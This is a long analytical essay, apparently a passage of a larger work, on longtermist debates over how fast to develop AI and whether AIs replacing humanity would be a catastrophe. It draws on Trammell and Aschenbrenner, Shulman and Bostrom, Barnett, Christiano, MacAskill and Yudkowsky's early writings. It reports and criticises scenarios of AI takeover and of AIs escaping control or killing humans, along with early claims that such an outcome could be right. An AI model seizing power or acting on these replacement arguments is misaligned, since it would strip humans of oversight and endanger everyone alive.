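The gain depends on every technology moving faster together. If protective institutions improve only with time, speeding up everything else will bring the dangers before the protection is ready. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, this reduces a positive chance of survival to zero. We therefore cannot use a model in which all technology speeds up equally to decide whether to speed up AI alone.

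The second part of the argument also assumes that governments respond sensibly as their citizens get richer. Present spending gives little reason to expect this. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what people sacrifice for safety, because it omits the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. But they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

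Rivalry is one likely cause of bad policy, an objection the researcher Carl Shulman raised to the first version of the paper in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. A country that fears conquest may develop a dangerous weapon however rich it is. Although wealth makes its people value their lives more, it doesn't help them trust neighbouring countries. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that an AI running the economy might not respond to growing wealth as people would. If its values became fixed before anyone understood that growth was adding to the danger, it might never take the right precautions.

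Even sensible governments may not reduce the danger if it comes from developing technologies rather than having them. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, any of which might destroy civilisation. Drawing faster doesn't change which balls are in the urn. If each of ten experiments carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving them all, whether they take a decade or a century, and could avoid the risk altogether only by stopping.

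Speed matters again if it makes each experiment more or less dangerous. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the time each advance takes, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). The total stays the same if ζ = 1 but doubles if ζ = 2, perhaps because researchers have no time to learn from one experiment before they start the next. Good policy can offset this, but mainly where one safety measure covers many experiments. Monitoring a city's sewage can protect against new viruses from all its laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety cabinets.

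AI seems more like the urn than the dangerous place we should leave quickly. Speed adds to the danger if a superintelligence built early is more likely to escape control because its builders haven't finished testing it. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument fails when the peak of danger is very high, as it might be with AI. That objection succeeds if going slower lets people lower the peak, but a high peak alone isn't enough, since spending less time there would still help. The same commenter noted that people can also raise the share of resources spent on safety without slowing growth, which most people worried about existential risk were trying to do.

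Some enthusiasts have drawn far stronger conclusions from *Existential Risk and Growth* than it supports. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* concluded that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all." 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, advised executives that risk "is outrun," although it also quotes the paper's statement that faster growth can increase the risk from experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. They expect much of the benefit of growth to come from bringing about strict regulation sooner. In a revised version of the paper (2025), they say that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high, but this claim is about the growth of technology in general.

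### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if humanity stays in danger indefinitely, people who think existential risk is high should usually place less value on reducing it. His reason is that a civilisation that will soon face another serious danger has a short future to protect.

Making this century perfectly safe adds only one century to humanity's expected survival if later centuries remain as dangerous as before. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, and let *V* be the number of further centuries humanity can expect to survive. Humanity has an 80% chance of getting through this century and would then have the same prospects again, so *V* = 0.8 × (1 + *V*), which makes *V* four. Removing all of this century's risk would raise it to five. If the risk were only 1% a century, removing this century's risk would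 raise *V* from 99 to 100.

A constant yearly risk of extinction weakens the priority of safety over speed, because it reduces the expected value of distant years just as a discount rate would. At 0.2% a year, humanity can expect about 500 more years. If a technology would greatly improve life but leave the risk unchanged, having it ten years sooner would add about 2% to the value of that future. A total utilitarian who thought life without the technology was worth very little would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction to get it ten years sooner. If life without it were half as good as life with it, she would accept about 1%.

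The 2% figure is the same as before, but this time the technology makes nobody safer, so she is risking extinction to get a better life sooner. Of the arguments from longtermist premises, this one comes closest to the bargain that critics describe. But it requires her to give up the belief that the future could last for millions of years, and with it most of the reason for thinking the future astronomically valuable.

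Longtermists usually reply that we live in a "time of perils," in which the risk is high now but will soon become very low. Thorstad thinks we have good reason to doubt this. He also criticised Aschenbrenner's attempt to explain why the risk would fall. According to *Summary*, Harris's (2023) account of his paper, Thorstad objected that the worst dangers come from technology, not from consumption, which drove the risk in the early model. In the current model, technology increases the risk directly, and its authors believe this avoids his criticism. The result still depends on governments responding well, and Thorstad's doubts seem reasonable while governments spend so little.

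But a longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Even a 1% chance of lasting that long makes the expected future ten million years long, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth about 100,000 years instead of five. Thorstad's objection therefore restores the case for speed only if one is almost certain that humanity will never reach safety.

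### A ban that never ends

Bostrom's 2002 paper counts "technological arrest," a permanent failure to develop further, as an existential disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue against halting technology without relying on that definition. If humanity froze its technology while any risk remained, the risk would keep accumulating until catastrophe was certain. Returning to the technology of 1924 would make us safer at first, but we would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If we repeated that century often enough, we would probably not survive.

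However, "eventually" can be a very long time. With a background risk of 0.2% a year, a frozen civilisation could expect to last about 500 years. If it had already eliminated every danger it had created, it could expect to last more than 870,000 years.

A ban on superintelligence alone would still let people dismantle nuclear weapons and learn to stop pandemics. If they reduced the background risk to its natural level, the chance of extinction from other causes during a thousand-year ban would be only about 0.1%. If the risk stayed at 0.2% a year, the chance would be 86%. This risk could therefore be most of the harm from a long delay, and longtermists who say a delay would do little harm because the stars will still be there are leaving it out.

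A permanent ban on superintelligence would suit a longtermist who is content with life on Earth. A total utilitarian who wants humanity to settle space could also accept one if human engineers could build the ships without superintelligence, because the ban might then delay settlement by only a few thousand years, which is trivial compared with a billion. If nobody could settle space without superintelligence, she could accept a ban for as long as research was making the technology safer, but she would want someone to be able to lift it eventually. But a reckless generation could then lift it too soon.

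Bostrom's writing supports long restraint better than his definition suggests. In his 2002 paper, he imagines a laboratory that has learned to build tiny machines atom by atom, when self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere are much easier to make than any defence against them. He says that countries should restrict the technology until they have reliable countermeasures, and be ready to use force against a country that refuses. Ord seems to have become more hopeful about restraint since his 2020 book, in which he recommended safety research instead of a moratorium. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he argues that a ban on superintelligence is possible.

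### Changing the order of inventions

Longtermists often try to avoid choosing between faster and slower progress by changing which technologies come first. Bostrom proposed this strategy, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks*. He wanted vaccines, protective clothing and sensors to arrive before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating machines before many countries could make the machines.

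He applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, which could help protect us from dangerous nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to protect us from superintelligence. Suppose each has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, but a superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1%. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has an 89% chance of surviving both. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 81%. This gives Bostrom a reason to want superintelligence early, but slowing nanotechnology would work just as well. The advantage also depends on superintelligence being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra time gained by developing nanotechnology first would cut that danger to 1%, the order makes no difference.

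The main objection is that nobody controls the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to prevent any feasible technology with large commercial potential. The same commercial pressure makes it hard to delay a technology for even ten years, so the part of his strategy that slows dangerous technologies has most of the problems of a ban. Speeding up protective technologies is easier, because a foundation can pay for better vaccines without anyone's permission, and this does some good even if it doesn't slow any weapons. But research that helps one scientist make a vaccine may help another make a deadlier virus.

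*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) favours developing protective technology, but warns that a military power might strike first if it expected its rivals to acquire effective defences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defences will work well enough against every weapon of mass destruction, but accepts that they could prevent some disasters.

The amount of control needed depends on the danger. Bostrom gives the example of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, where a rule may solve the problem even if some factories break it. A vaccine that arrives a year before an engineered virus could save most people, even if its makers had hoped to have it ten years ahead. But if a machine can copy itself in the wild, a single laboratory that ignored the agreed order could be enough to kill everyone.

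## Whether replacing humans with other minds counts as a catastrophe

The case for putting safety ahead of speed rests on the value of survival, so it depends on whether the survivors must be human. If a universe of happy AIs would be as good as a universe of happy people, a total utilitarian has much less reason to fear an AI that replaces us. Bostrom's arithmetic would then be a much weaker answer to the critics.

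### Who belongs to "humanity"

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, quoted in full in *Existential risk* by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, covers threats to Earth-originating intelligent life and its potential. But the same paper also describes an existential risk as one that imperils humankind as a whole. According to IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge used a definition that referred to "our entire species." So researchers in one small field used the same term for two different things.

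*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) clarifies that "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, because Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological boundaries of a species match what we have reason to value. If our descendants altered themselves so much that they could no longer have children with people like us, that need not be a catastrophe, and permanently preventing such changes might be one. The same definition applies to "human extinction," the first item on his list of existential catastrophes, so that item doesn't cover a future in which our species dies out and worthwhile machines carry on.

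According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if we were to "merge or replace ourselves with intelligent machines," but it might be if the machines had a far lower quality of life than humans.

The critics are therefore right that Bostrom's institute used a definition under which our species could vanish without an existential catastrophe. But falling outside the definition doesn't make something acceptable. A war that killed a billion people would also fall outside it if civilisation recovered. The same page says that preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. It calls this work a dominant priority but specifies "deontologically permissible methods," meaning ones that don't break moral rules such as the one against killing.

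In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks adds that the institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk" from "hx-risk," a threat to humans specifically, to "de-emphasize the harmfulness of human extinction." He gives no source, and no origin for the term "hx-risk" has been found. The institute did make the distinction, since its answer about intelligent machines depends on it, but the motive is Hendrycks's inference. Bostrom's stated reason was that our descendants might change for the better, and he warned that a species that replaced us might lack the qualities we value, however intelligent it was.

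### Four futures

Suppose that AI development could end in one of four ways: nothing survives, machines that feel nothing spread across the galaxy, flourishing AIs spread across it without us, or humans and AIs both flourish, and that everyone alive is killed in the first three.

| Future | Total utilitarianism | Person-affecting view | Humanity valued for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing survives | Very bad | Very bad | Very bad |
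| Unfeeling machines | Equally bad, or worse | Equally bad | Equally bad |
| Flourishing AIs, no humans | Excellent | Equally bad | Bad, but better than nothing if AIs' happiness also matters |
| Humans and AIs together | Excellent | Best | Best |

The unfeeling machines might count as intelligent life, but their future would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because they would have destroyed the potential for anything desirable. A total utilitarian could even prefer an empty galaxy to one occupied by the machines, because they might use up stars that would have benefited some other form of life.

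She would find it harder to choose between the last two futures. If AIs get much more happiness out of each star than humans do, she would rather the AIs had all the stars. The loss from keeping humans is tiny if humans use one star in ten thousand, but large if they insist on using half.

On the person-affecting view, the first three futures rank equally because the same people die in each. But this view counts only harm to people, not the loss of the species. If everyone freely decided not to have children and the last generation died contented in old age, nobody would have lost anything, so the view would give no reason to object to the end of humanity.

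Someone who values humanity for its own sake would object even then. Many people would not let Venice sink in exchange for a larger and more comfortable city elsewhere, and she might feel the same way about our species. She can accept that AIs have value and still think that their happiness, however great, would not replace what was lost.

### Beings that get more from less

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that it will probably become possible to build minds that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do. They call such a mind a super-beneficiary. Hendrycks complains that this is a more palatable name for the "utility monster" of an old objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom used the older term in an early draft, and the later version does not hide the connection. In it they explain that "utility monster" is pejorative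 and potentially offensive, and they quote the original objection that utilitarianism seems to require us all to be sacrificed to the monster.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds could surpass us. Some concern how much life the same resources could support. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware would also help, since a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than ours could live through a thousand years of experience in one year.

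Digital minds might also feel greater pleasure than humans can. Evolution seems to have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal affects those chances as much. A designer could make pleasure as intense as the worst pain. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, the designer could build a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars, a desire that is already satisfied.

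*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom's argument seems to conflate a single mind that benefits unusually from resources with a large number of ordinary minds. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that gains more from resources than any human could, but their first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could soon outnumber us. The difference matters to anyone who thinks a hospital should give its last bed to the person who needs it most, however many others would each benefit a little. On that view, the neediest patient might lose the bed to a single being with an overwhelming need, but not to a crowd whose needs are no greater than hers.

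The number of digital minds could still cause problems for humans even if nobody accepted utilitarianism. Suppose a government pays every citizen the same basic income because AI has taken their jobs, and digital minds qualify. They could multiply until an equal share was too small to keep a human alive. In a democracy, they could also outvote humans and change property law. To avoid this, society would have to either favour humans over minds with an equal moral claim or restrict how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom think restrictions could be fair, because we would probably accept them for ourselves if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

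Shulman and Bostrom write in the paper that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian should give them all our resources and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful." They present this as an implication of the theory and immediately add that many ethical views reject it. But they also say that people who think it important to create good new lives would see a failure to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe.

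They propose a compromise. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would find the split 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Someone with ordinary human concerns might find it more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be worth far more than everything we have today. Hendrycks calls that share a terrarium. Applied to the ten trillion stars in Bostrom's 2003 calculation, it would be a billion stars.

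The division is meant to make both all-or-nothing outcomes less likely, an aim that Hendrycks understates when he describes the paper as one that "stops short" of giving AIs everything. But he is right that total utilitarianism doesn't recommend the compromise by itself, since giving everything to the AIs is still 0.01% better by that standard. Shulman and Bostrom therefore need other reasons, and they mention three: the chance that one's moral theory is mistaken, respect for people with other values, and the practical advantages of a deal.

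The first of these reasons is powerful. Suppose someone gives some credence to a view on which only humans matter and the rest to total utilitarianism. The best option on each view scores 1 and the worst scores 0, while the compromise scores 0.9999 on the total view and 0.9 on the human one. This person should choose the compromise as long as their credence in the human view is between about 0.01% and 91%. Hardly anyone who has thought about the question could have a credence outside that range.

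However, the result depends on giving the two theories equal weight. A total utilitarian might say that far more is at stake under her theory, because it counts so many more lives. If its stakes count a million times as much, the woman should give the AIs everything unless she is more than 99% sure of the human view. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would give the AIs everything, but they find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans.

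Sharing the world would be difficult. The AIs would outnumber and outthink us, and a promise made before they existed might not bind them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect human rights and would design their successors to want the same. They ask whether engineering a mind to consent is wrong, as many people would think it is with a child. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad argue that if AIs deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating AIs and creating ones that threaten us. A utilitarian who gave up on sharing the world would be left with the choice that worries Hendrycks.

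### Barnett's challenge to the case for delay

Barnett has also accused effective altruists of not taking their own impartiality seriously. He says the usual longtermist argument for delaying AI applies Bostrom's comparison of risk and delay. In his view, that comparison works for an asteroid because it would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that replaced us would probably build one of their own. A strict utilitarian who is indifferent between species should then ask how good that civilisation would be. Barnett thinks most supporters of delay skip this question because they want the human species to continue for its own sake.

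He compares the change to one generation replacing another. Everyone now alive will die and leave the world to people with different values, and we don't call that a catastrophe. He also asks readers to replace "human values" with "North American values" in arguments about AI and see whether the arguments still sound impartial.

Barnett still regards everyone's death as a disaster, and he doesn't rule out a utilitarian case for delay. Someone could argue that AIs will probably feel nothing, or that they will care less about wellbeing than humans do. But he says that effective altruists have rarely produced evidence for either claim, and that many of them expect AIs to be conscious.

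He is right that the asteroid is a poor comparison, and this is a real gap in the simplest longtermist defence. But a total utilitarian doesn't need to think the AIs' future worthless. Let *v* be its value as a fraction of the value of a future that humans guide, let *T* be the number of usable years, and suppose that a delay would remove a 1% chance of takeover. The longest delay worth accepting is

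*d* = 0.01 × (1 − *v*) × *T*.

With a billion usable years and a worthless AI future, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is Bostrom's figure. The delay falls to five million years if the AI future would be half as good as ours, and to 100,000 years if it would be 99% as good. Barnett's argument therefore requires an AI civilisation's expected value to be almost exactly equal to ours or higher, which is a stronger claim than that it could have great value.

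He answers that an AI civilisation might be much worse than ours or much better, and that we should suspend judgment because we are equally ignorant about both possibilities. Critics on the forum objected that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since we know that human lives can be worth living and know nothing comparable about AIs.

In a separate exchange, Barnett imagined two ways for everyone alive to die. In one, people enjoy a century of utopia, then die painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the world. In the other, people suffer for two years and die in agony, and a new population of humans replaces them. He expects most people to prefer the first, and they surely would. But that preference shows only that people don't value the species above everything else. To test whether they value it at all, he would have to give people the same lives and deaths in both cases and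 change only who comes afterwards.

### Reasons to object to a takeover

An AI civilisation could be enormous and contain very little happiness. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many effective altruists dismiss such a future because they picture a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, a stock example of a pointless goal. An AI with strange goals could still be conscious, but a civilisation that doesn't aim at happiness would produce it only as a side effect. A paperclip company might employ contented workers, but only as many as it needed and only as contented as the work required, and it would make them miserable if that made them work faster. Such a civilisation could create vastly fewer good lives than one that tries to create them.

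Barnett's comparison with the next generation is weak for a similar reason. Parents and children share genes and a culture, and usually want many of the same things. One critic said it would be terrible if the next generation cared about almost nothing that mattered to him, but that this was very unlikely with children and quite likely with AIs. Barnett replied that AIs won't be a random sample of possible minds, because people will train them on human writing. This is reasonable, and such training may make their values more familiar. However, an AI can learn what people value without valuing it, just as a fraudster can understand honesty.

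Even someone who would welcome AI successors has reason to oppose an AI takeover, because it is a bad way to choose successors. The AI that seizes power will be one that was able and willing to do so, and neither trait is a reason to expect it to treat other minds well. A bad choice could also last a very long time, since according to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, AGI would make it possible to preserve a chosen set of values, good or bad, for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

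Uncertainty is a further reason to wait, even if our ignorance is as symmetrical as Barnett says. Suppose a human-guided future is worth 1, and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. Handing over the world now has an expected value of 1, the same as never handing it over. But if people keep control until they find out which kind of AI they have, they can hand over the world in the good case and refuse in the bad one, for an expected value of 1.5. This benefit depends on people learning which kind they have and being willing to act on it.

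Finally, killing people violates their rights. If eight billion people have a right not to be killed, nobody may kill them to make room for happier beings, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to use his organs to save five others. Shulman and Bostrom note that many rights-based theories treat giving away your own possessions as generous but not required, and giving away other people's as forbidden. So a person can believe that a universe of AIs would be the best outcome and still think it wrong to bring it about by force.

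Rights are the most direct protection against the replacement claim, but they don't forbid a voluntary end to humanity. It is also less clear how rights apply to risk, since we let people drive cars that might kill a stranger, and someone has to decide how large a risk is too large. And if AIs can have rights, some ways we might protect ourselves from them could be wrong.

### Which AIs would make good successors

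In 2018, Christiano, who supports putting safety ahead of speed, asked when we should be happy to give the universe to an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what we want. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, the future under a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as the future with an aligned AI.

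His guess for unaligned AIs in general was 25%, though he was very uncertain and thought more reflection could move it to zero or above 90%. By that guess, the average unaligned AI would fall far short of passing his test. If the earlier calculation uses 25%, removing a 1% chance of takeover is worth 7.5 million years of delay, not much less than Bostrom's ten million.

Christiano warned against confusing an AI that deserves compassion with one that would use the universe well. Evidence that AIs can suffer is a reason to treat them kindly, but it is weak evidence about what they would do with the universe. Christiano worried that companies would build AIs that were very good at seeming sympathetic, so that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster. He thought people who welcome AIs as our children should also consider that the AIs might resemble an automated PepsiCo, spreading through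 space in pursuit of something like profit.

Christiano still believed that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His main example, which he admitted was wildly impractical, was a simulated Earth on which intelligent life evolves. If its inhabitants turned out to be kind, we might show them the real world and hand it over to them. Although nobody would have designed them to obey us, their history would resemble ours, and he doubted that small differences, such as a planet 10% smaller, would make their lives much less valuable.

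He also made an argument from fairness. Other civilisations may face the same choice, and each might do better to trust a decent unaligned AI than to run a serious risk of extinction. This is a longtermist's argument for accepting replacement in some circumstances, but Christiano meant it as a fallback in case aligning AI proved too hard. He strongly preferred an aligned AI, even to an unaligned one that would probably be good, because it would give people time before they decided anything irreversible.

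### When survival is no longer the main worry

If AIs are likely to outlast us in any case, what they will be like matters more to a longtermist than whether anything survives. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that many longtermists now work on dangers that would probably leave people alive, such as a small group using AI to seize permanent power. Her reasons are that AIs have turned out to understand human wishes better than many people expected, that progress has been gradual enough for ambitious people to plan how to exploit it, and that the American government seems less willing to restrain them. But she isn't sure the change is justified, because preventing extinction clearly affects the distant future, while the effects of most other actions fade. She also suspects that longtermists may partly be following fashion.

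In the discussion of her post, MacAskill gave a more radical explanation, writing that AI safety "isn't about preventing 'extinction' in the relevant sense," because AIs that took power from us would almost certainly go on to settle space. Even if a plague wiped out humanity, he thought another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve on Earth. (Bostrom had called this "very far from certain.") MacAskill therefore saw a less than 1% chance that something this century would stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, but a more than 50% chance that something this century would meaningfully change the long-term value of our civilisation. On these figures, a longtermist should worry mainly about who guides the future.

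MacAskill also expects humans to survive an AI takeover, because keeping us alive would require almost nothing from the AIs. He put the chance that our species would still exist after 2100 at more than half, and perhaps 80% or higher. He estimated that our whole civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AIs with a slight interest in us would be enough. Others in the discussion were less hopeful. One thought there were compelling arguments that a takeover would most likely end in extinction, and another expected that either very few people or almost everyone would be killed.

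Readers could easily mistake his figure of less than 1% for the risk to humans. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI takes over this century and, using his more hopeful figure, a 20% chance that our species then dies out. The risk of human extinction is then 2%, or an expected 160 million deaths among people now alive, but none of this counts towards his 1% if the AIs reach the stars. Someone who adopted his sense of "extinction" could leave those deaths out of the calculation without deciding that they were acceptable.

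## What early effective altruists and their forerunners wrote

The writings that come closest to accepting extinction for the sake of faster technology predate effective altruism. Yudkowsky wrote most of them between 1996 and 2001, starting when he was about seventeen, and later repudiated them. He wrote for people who looked forward to the singularity, which he defined as the creation of intelligence greater than ours.

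Yudkowsky took the idea from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He also asked whether we could guide events "so that we may survive." For a time, Yudkowsky stopped treating survival as the main question.

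### Yudkowsky's case for haste

Yudkowsky was at first sure that superintelligent AIs would be ethical and would therefore upgrade him into one of them. By September 1998 he still believed they would be ethical but no longer concluded that they would upgrade him. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told fellow transhumanists that the AIs might take us apart for our atoms because "simple efficiency may require it." He asked, "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater," and answered that all earlier generations had died too, and that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years. He said his dedication to the singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of such outcomes varied between 0% and 90%, but added that we might not die at all.

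That message contains both the replacement claim and the gamble claim, and no critic has had to exaggerate it. But Yudkowsky wasn't adding up the happiness of future people, as a longtermist would. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) held that "questions of morality are questions of truth," so a mind that became intelligent enough would discover the right goals and drop any arbitrary ones people had programmed into it. He gave an 85% chance that there was a level of intelligence at which this became certain. He couldn't say what the right goals were. He thought we would die if the AIs needed atoms and saw no value in humans, but that they might make us like themselves if they did see value in us. He found excellent arguments on both sides and concluded, "I don't have the vaguest idea."

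On this view, an AI that killed everyone would be doing the right thing, and we would agree if we were clever enough to follow its reasoning. In December 1999 someone asked Yudkowsky on a mailing list whether he would fight an AI that decided to end the human race. In *Re: purpose of AIs*, he answered that he would "willingly lay down" his life "for the greatest good." He explained that if he fought the AI and won, his own mind would eventually grow until he saw that it had been right, and he would then kill himself and bring it back. In another message that year, he thought an AI might preserve a "suboptimal humanity" if killing us would scare other species away from building their own AIs. He suggested an octillionth of resources as our share, far less than Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01%.

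Yudkowsky also favoured haste because he expected humanity to destroy itself. He argued in July 1999 that technology had always favoured attack over defence, so that eventually "one guy with a basement lab can blow up the planet." He feared nanotechnology most. den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes him as giving humanity no more than a 30% chance of "making it." His most realistic dates were 2020 for a self-improving AI and some time before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology, so at the ordinary pace AI would arrive at least five years too late.

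Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed building an AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI research, and to evade it if it passed anyway.

Someone who cared only about human survival might have agreed with him, given his premises. Suppose that, if nobody speeds up AI, there is a 70% chance that a war kills everyone before it arrives, and that the AI has a 50% chance of sparing us. If people wait, humanity has a 15% chance of surviving both. If they build the AI first and it prevents the war, the chance is 50%. This is the argument from background risk, with a risk so high that almost any gamble looks prudent. Its weak points are the probability of war, for which he had little evidence, and the assumption that nobody could work to make the AI more likely to spare us.

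In *The Plan to Singularity*, however, he defined failure as an event that "destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System," so an AI that killed us and survived would not have counted. But he also said that most of his readers would want to share the singularity with as much of humanity as possible, and that a war with billions of deaths would probably be at least a partial failure.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave two reasons for speed. He wrote that our best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible," and that delay would condemn people now living to die of old age. He added that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay that way. A few lines later he considered the case in which we knew for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. Even this "Shiva-Singularity," he wrote, "might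 still be a goal that all of humanity could share," because dying to create something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

This passage comes closer to the charge than any other in the record, because in it he takes extinction as certain and still sees a case for going ahead. He called this possibility much less attractive than the one he hoped for, which Yudkowsky (1999), in *Dreams of Transcendence*, had described as "endless growth for every human being." He also thought that someone would build either a superweapon or a superintelligence sooner or later, so he was choosing between ways for humanity to end. He required anyone who expected extermination to expect it for themselves as well. That rules out a private escape, but billions of other people would still die for something better without having agreed to it.

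### The recantation

Yudkowsky's views had begun to change by 2001. In that year's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether a transhuman mind would be benevolent and tried to work out how to design one that was. He later dated his full change of mind to late 2002 and explained it in a series of 2008 essays.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument that had convinced him in 1997. He had reasoned that either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect any expected value calculation and we can act as if life has a meaning. Humans have argued for 2,500 years about what the meaning is, so we need a superintelligence to find it. If someone objects that the superintelligence might wipe us out, then either wiping us out is right, or nothing is right and the objection has no force.

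He now thought the argument had more flaws than he could count. Zero was not a special value, because if every outcome were worth 100, all choices would still be equally good and that possibility would drop out too. More seriously, he had assumed that by "right" people mean whatever reasoning would compel any mind to act. Without that assumption there was a third possibility, which now worried him most, that a superintelligence would kill everyone and this would be a catastrophe.

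He also rejected the haste. "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding," he wrote. He still accepted that many lives had been at stake, and perhaps "the very survival of Earth-originating intelligent life" if nanoweapons came first, but he argued that good reasons for hurrying don't make a half-understood machine any safer.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a difficulty with this in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another of the 2008 essays. He wrote that making an AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so a team that insisted on safety was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky replied that he had worked out a handful of basic problems which other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding, and that these problems "look like automatic killers to me." Legg had a point, because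 a careful team that finishes second may change nothing. But his objection is a reason to slow the other teams down, which the younger Yudkowsky had opposed on principle, and not a reason to build an unsafe AI sooner.

He had grown up with that principle. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled his father saying that under the present system the authorities would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. He had already used the line in *The Singularitarian Principles* when arguing against suppressing any technology.

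Yudkowsky did recant, and he gave up the project he had planned his life around, but he kept the hope behind it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written with Nate Soares to accompany their book against building superintelligence, he says he spent several years as an accelerationist before he realised that making AI safe "didn't come free." The two still say they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter minds.

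Critics can fairly quote the early texts, and Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* opens with their failed predictions, including one that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. That failure matters because the argument that survival required haste depended on the date being roughly right. But the texts are evidence only of what one young man believed before 2002. The people who founded effective altruism several years later could read his blog, where he was explaining why he had been wrong.

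### Bostrom and his fellow transhumanists

Bostrom published *Existential Risks* in 2002, in a journal founded by transhumanists, whose hopes he shared. He wrote that technologies such as machine intelligence brought "unprecedented opportunities and risks." But one of the disasters he listed was a badly programmed superintelligence. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. In 1998, Yudkowsky would have expected so intelligent a machine to outgrow such a silly goal, but Bostrom saw no reason why it should.

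That disagreement matters greatly for how fast to develop superintelligence. If intelligence brings good goals with it, the first superintelligence will do what is right whoever builds it, and waiting gains little. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on how carefully people work beforehand. Bostrom proposed, as a rule of thumb, maximising the probability of an "okay outcome," meaning one that avoids existential disaster. The rule contradicts the speed claim, and it permits a gamble only to avoid a greater risk of disaster. It is compatible with the replacement claim because of how he defined disaster.

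Other transhumanists of the period did treat speed as plainly good. Gleiberman (2023), a historical study in *Effective Altruism*, collects several examples. In 2002 the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, presented AI as a way to solve cancer, AIDS and world hunger, and asked donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for research on ageing, argued that a cure for ageing would add more healthy years than feeding the starving, because more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that hardly ever kill the young.

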